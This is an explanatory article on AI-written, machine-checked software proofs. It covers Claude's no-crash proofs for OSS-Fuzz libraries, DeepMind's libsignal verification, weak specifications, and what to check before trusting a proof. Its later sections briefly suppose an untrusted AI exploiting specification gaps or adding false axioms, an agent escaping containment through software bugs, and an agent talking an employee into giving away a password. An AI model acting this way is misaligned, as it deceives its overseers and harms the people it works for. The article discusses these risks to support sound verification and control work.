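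The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a short program that passes arbitrary data to a library, for example to its image decoder, while a tool tries millions of inputs in the hope of causing a crash. Claude turned such tests into specifications. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, the theorem for each of 239 tests has roughly this form:

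$$\text{for every input } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally on } x$$

Exiting normally means exiting without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put into their own code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

The specification was a clever choice because the same property makes sense for all 123 libraries and programmers had already written the tests, so nobody had to describe what each library is for. But the property is much weaker than what people proved about seL4, since a decoder that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy it.

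The proofs are about the compiled machine code that a processor runs, so a compiler mistake can't invalidate them. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total at 180 million lines, about 900 times as many as for seL4. At the seL4 team's rate, writing them would take 18,000 person-years. This comparison exaggerates Claude's achievement, because reasoning about machine code takes far more steps than reasoning about C and AI-written proofs can be long-winded, but nobody would have attempted the job by hand.

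RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") reports that looking for proofs also exposed hundreds of hidden bugs. In one decompression routine, a counter could drop below zero. A 32-bit counter that can't hold negative numbers jumps from 0 to 4,294,967,295 when a program subtracts 1, and a program that relies on it may then write far outside its own memory. Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers could have kept missing it for years because they tend to use small inputs, which run faster. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude corrected the errors it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected versions.

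The proofs cover single-threaded programs on RISC-V, a processor design with a simple set of instructions, in a simplified model of Linux. Each program must also be statically linked, meaning it contains all the library code it needs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes the study's acknowledgment that most people use these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different version of the standard C library. So the theorems don't apply to the copies most people have. The bug fixes are more widely useful, since an error in the source code usually affects every version compiled from it.

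Leip describes a first step towards the common case. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 started the work in mid-September and published it on 30 October. They proved a security property of one program compiled for x86 with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. Even the start-up code was hard to verify. It compares two strings with a routine of 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while the C library in the RISC-V study does the same in 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

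Tegmark's group had planned to verify Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A Google DeepMind team has since verified the encryption code in libsignal, the app's core library, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. People directed the work, and Gemini agents wrote the specifications, the proofs and the instruction-level model of an ARM processor. About 1.2 million lines of Lean concern the protocol's mathematics, and another 5.3 million show that the compiled code implements the protocol. The agents flagged about 1% of the code for human review.

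The proof covers one library and a little supporting code around it, so Tom's Hardware goes too far in concluding that Signal is safe. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the app or the phone's operating system, and it doesn't protect against a thief who knows the passcode. Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind the encryption are hard to solve, either. Within those limits, this is still a strong result, because encryption code has a precise specification and even a rare error in it can be disastrous.

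### A sorting function that returns nothing

Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded a start-up that uses AI to verify software, thinks the methods that recently settled large open problems in mathematics will also work on programs. Metz quotes him in *Cyber Defence* but adds that software is messier than mathematics, and that someone first has to specify how an application should behave. Specifying even a very simple function can go wrong.

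Suppose an engineer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and writes the specification "the output is in increasing order, with ties allowed". An AI could submit this program:

```
def sort(x):
    return []
```

It comes with a valid proof. A list is out of order only if some number in it is followed by a smaller one, and an empty list has no numbers. The proof checker would be right to accept this. Adding requirements one at a time helps less than one might expect. For the input [2, 1, 2], the right answer is [1, 2, 2], but other answers keep getting through:

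| The output must be in order and | A wrong answer that passes |
|---|---|
| nothing else | [] |
| have the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| also contain only numbers from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| also leave out no number from the input | [1, 1, 2] |
| contain each number exactly as often as the input does | none |

Written out for an input $x$ and an output $y$ of length $n$, the final version is

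$$y_1\le y_2\le\dots\le y_n\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{count}(v,y)=\mathrm{count}(v,x)\ \text{ for every number } v$$

Only one list satisfies both conditions, because the smallest number has to come first, repeated as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on. Any output that meets this specification is therefore correct.

The specification still allows bad programs. A program could try every possible order until it finds the right one, but a list of 20 numbers has about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders, and trying a billion per second could take 77 years. If the list contains customer records instead of numbers, the engineer also has to decide how the program should handle two customers with the same name.

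Bursuc and colleagues found such gaps in their own benchmark. One Lean task is to write a program that inserts items into a data structure called a heap and removes them again, and to prove that removing them all gives a sorted list. If that were the only requirement, a program that threw away every item on arrival would pass. The researchers report results for tasks from this source separately because the specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. They also checked by hand a random sample of the successful solutions in their main results, and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The models hadn't cheated in these cases, since they had met the specification as written.

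A capable AI with goals of its own could deliberately exploit gaps in the specification. It can't get a false theorem past a sound checker, but it can look for a program that meets the specification and also does harm that the specification doesn't forbid. Software from an untrusted AI therefore needs a better specification than software from an honest programmer.

Another Anthropic experiment suggests that AI finds many more bugs when it has a good specification. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule that its programmers had in mind but often never wrote down. Claude Mythos 5 tried to prove informally, without a proof checker, that each program was correct, and to find an input that exposed the bug. It found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the rule from the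 code, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rule.

Some of the newest models could recall older bugs in the set without seeing the code, so the absolute numbers may be too high. The difference between the numbers is more informative, but it probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers supplied the rule that the bug broke. An engineer specifying a new program doesn't know in advance which rule will matter.

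### What to check before trusting a proof

A buyer who receives a program with a proof doesn't have to read the proof, but does have to check the specification, the assumptions, the proof checker, the compiler and the hardware. The seL4 proof, as it stood in 2009, and the proofs about the 123 libraries compare as follows.

| What to check | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The kernel does only what its abstract specification allows | The program exits normally |
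| Assumptions | The start-up and assembly code are correct | Inputs under 64 MB, one thread, a simplified Linux |
| Proof checker | Isabelle | Rocq |
| Compiler | Trusted | Not involved, since the proofs concern compiled code |
| Hardware | An ARM processor that works as documented | A RISC-V processor that matches the model |

The seL4 team later extended its proof to the compiled kernel, which removed the compiler from the list of things to trust.

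The assumptions behind a proof can be surprisingly specific. Leip lists several for the x86 proof, including that the processor is the same model as the one in the developers' test machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. A buyer with a different processor would need a new proof, or at least an argument that the difference doesn't matter. The theorem also still holds if the program crashes while starting up.

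The buyer should find out how large the proof checker is and whether anyone has written a second one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean has had bugs but now, like Metamath, has checkers in several programming languages. Such cross-checks matter more as AI-written proofs get longer. The article's main example is a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, a kernel bug briefly let a false disproof of another famous conjecture pass in the summer of 2026. If that report is right, checker bugs are a real danger, and running a second kernel on the same proof is an easy precaution. The buyer should also have the checker list every axiom the proof uses, because an AI may have added a false one.

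Even a correct program needs other software to run. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fuzzed a version of the compression library zlib written and verified in Lean. He found a buffer overflow, an error that writes data outside the memory reserved for it, in Lean's runtime, the unverified code that every compiled Lean program depends on. The theorem about zlib was still true, but the program people would run was vulnerable. A proof about the final machine code would have had to cover the runtime, which is a good reason to prefer such proofs when they are practical.

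An attack on hardware can break a guarantee even when the software has no faults, as Rowhammer does by exploiting memory chips. Hardware can also leak information through timing. A proof about an encryption routine's output doesn't cover how long the routine takes, and attackers have worked out secret keys from differences in that time.

Buyers of "formally verified" software should ask for the theorem and a readable list of everything it assumes, since vendors may be tempted to offer only the label. The abstract specification for seL4 took about four person-months to write, a small fraction of the work on the proof.

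### Software around an AI and the AI itself

These proofs are all about ordinary software rather than neural networks. AI systems run on such software, so proofs about it can make them more secure. An attacker who steals a model's weights probably gets in through a bug in an operating system or a library, and an AI agent that escapes from its restricted environment may use the same kind of bug.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and its partners built a more unusual example, a program that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). Someone who pays for an expensive model can then check that the company didn't use a cheaper one, and an outside evaluator can confirm that the model the public uses is the one that passed the tests. This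 is close to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that hardware should act only when given a proof.

FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model normally, which is acceptable for spot checks but not for every reply. Checking the proof of a reply takes about 17 seconds. The team used Lean to prove that its checking method is sound, but doesn't guarantee that the published paper, the Lean version and the program people run all describe the same method, so someone has to compare them by hand.

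The proof establishes where a reply came from, but the reply can still be false or dangerous. The same limit applies to any proof about the software that runs a model. A proof that a program carries out a transformer's calculations correctly for every possible set of weights is useful, but it holds equally for a helpful model and for one trained to deceive. To prove that a particular model is safe, engineers would have to use facts about its weights, which brings back the difficulties of verifying or interpreting a large network.

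Containment has a similar limit. Engineers could probably prove that an AI agent can send messages only through one approved channel. But if the agent is allowed to write emails, it could still use one to talk an employee into giving away a password. Ruling that out would require a specification of harmful persuasion and a model of the people who read the emails.

Vericoding avoids this problem when the AI's only job is to write programs. The model can then remain a black box, as in the earlier example of an AI that translates C into Rust. Even a completely untrusted model could write a great deal of valuable software, such as an encryption library or the controller for a water tank, provided the specification is good enough and the model has no other way to affect the world.

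Having AI write software with a proof doesn't cover most of what people currently ask language models to do, such as answering a medical question or summarising a meeting. These tasks, like detecting sarcasm, have no formal specification. A model could still write a program for them, but for now that program would most likely have to call a neural network, and the proof would not cover that network's answers.
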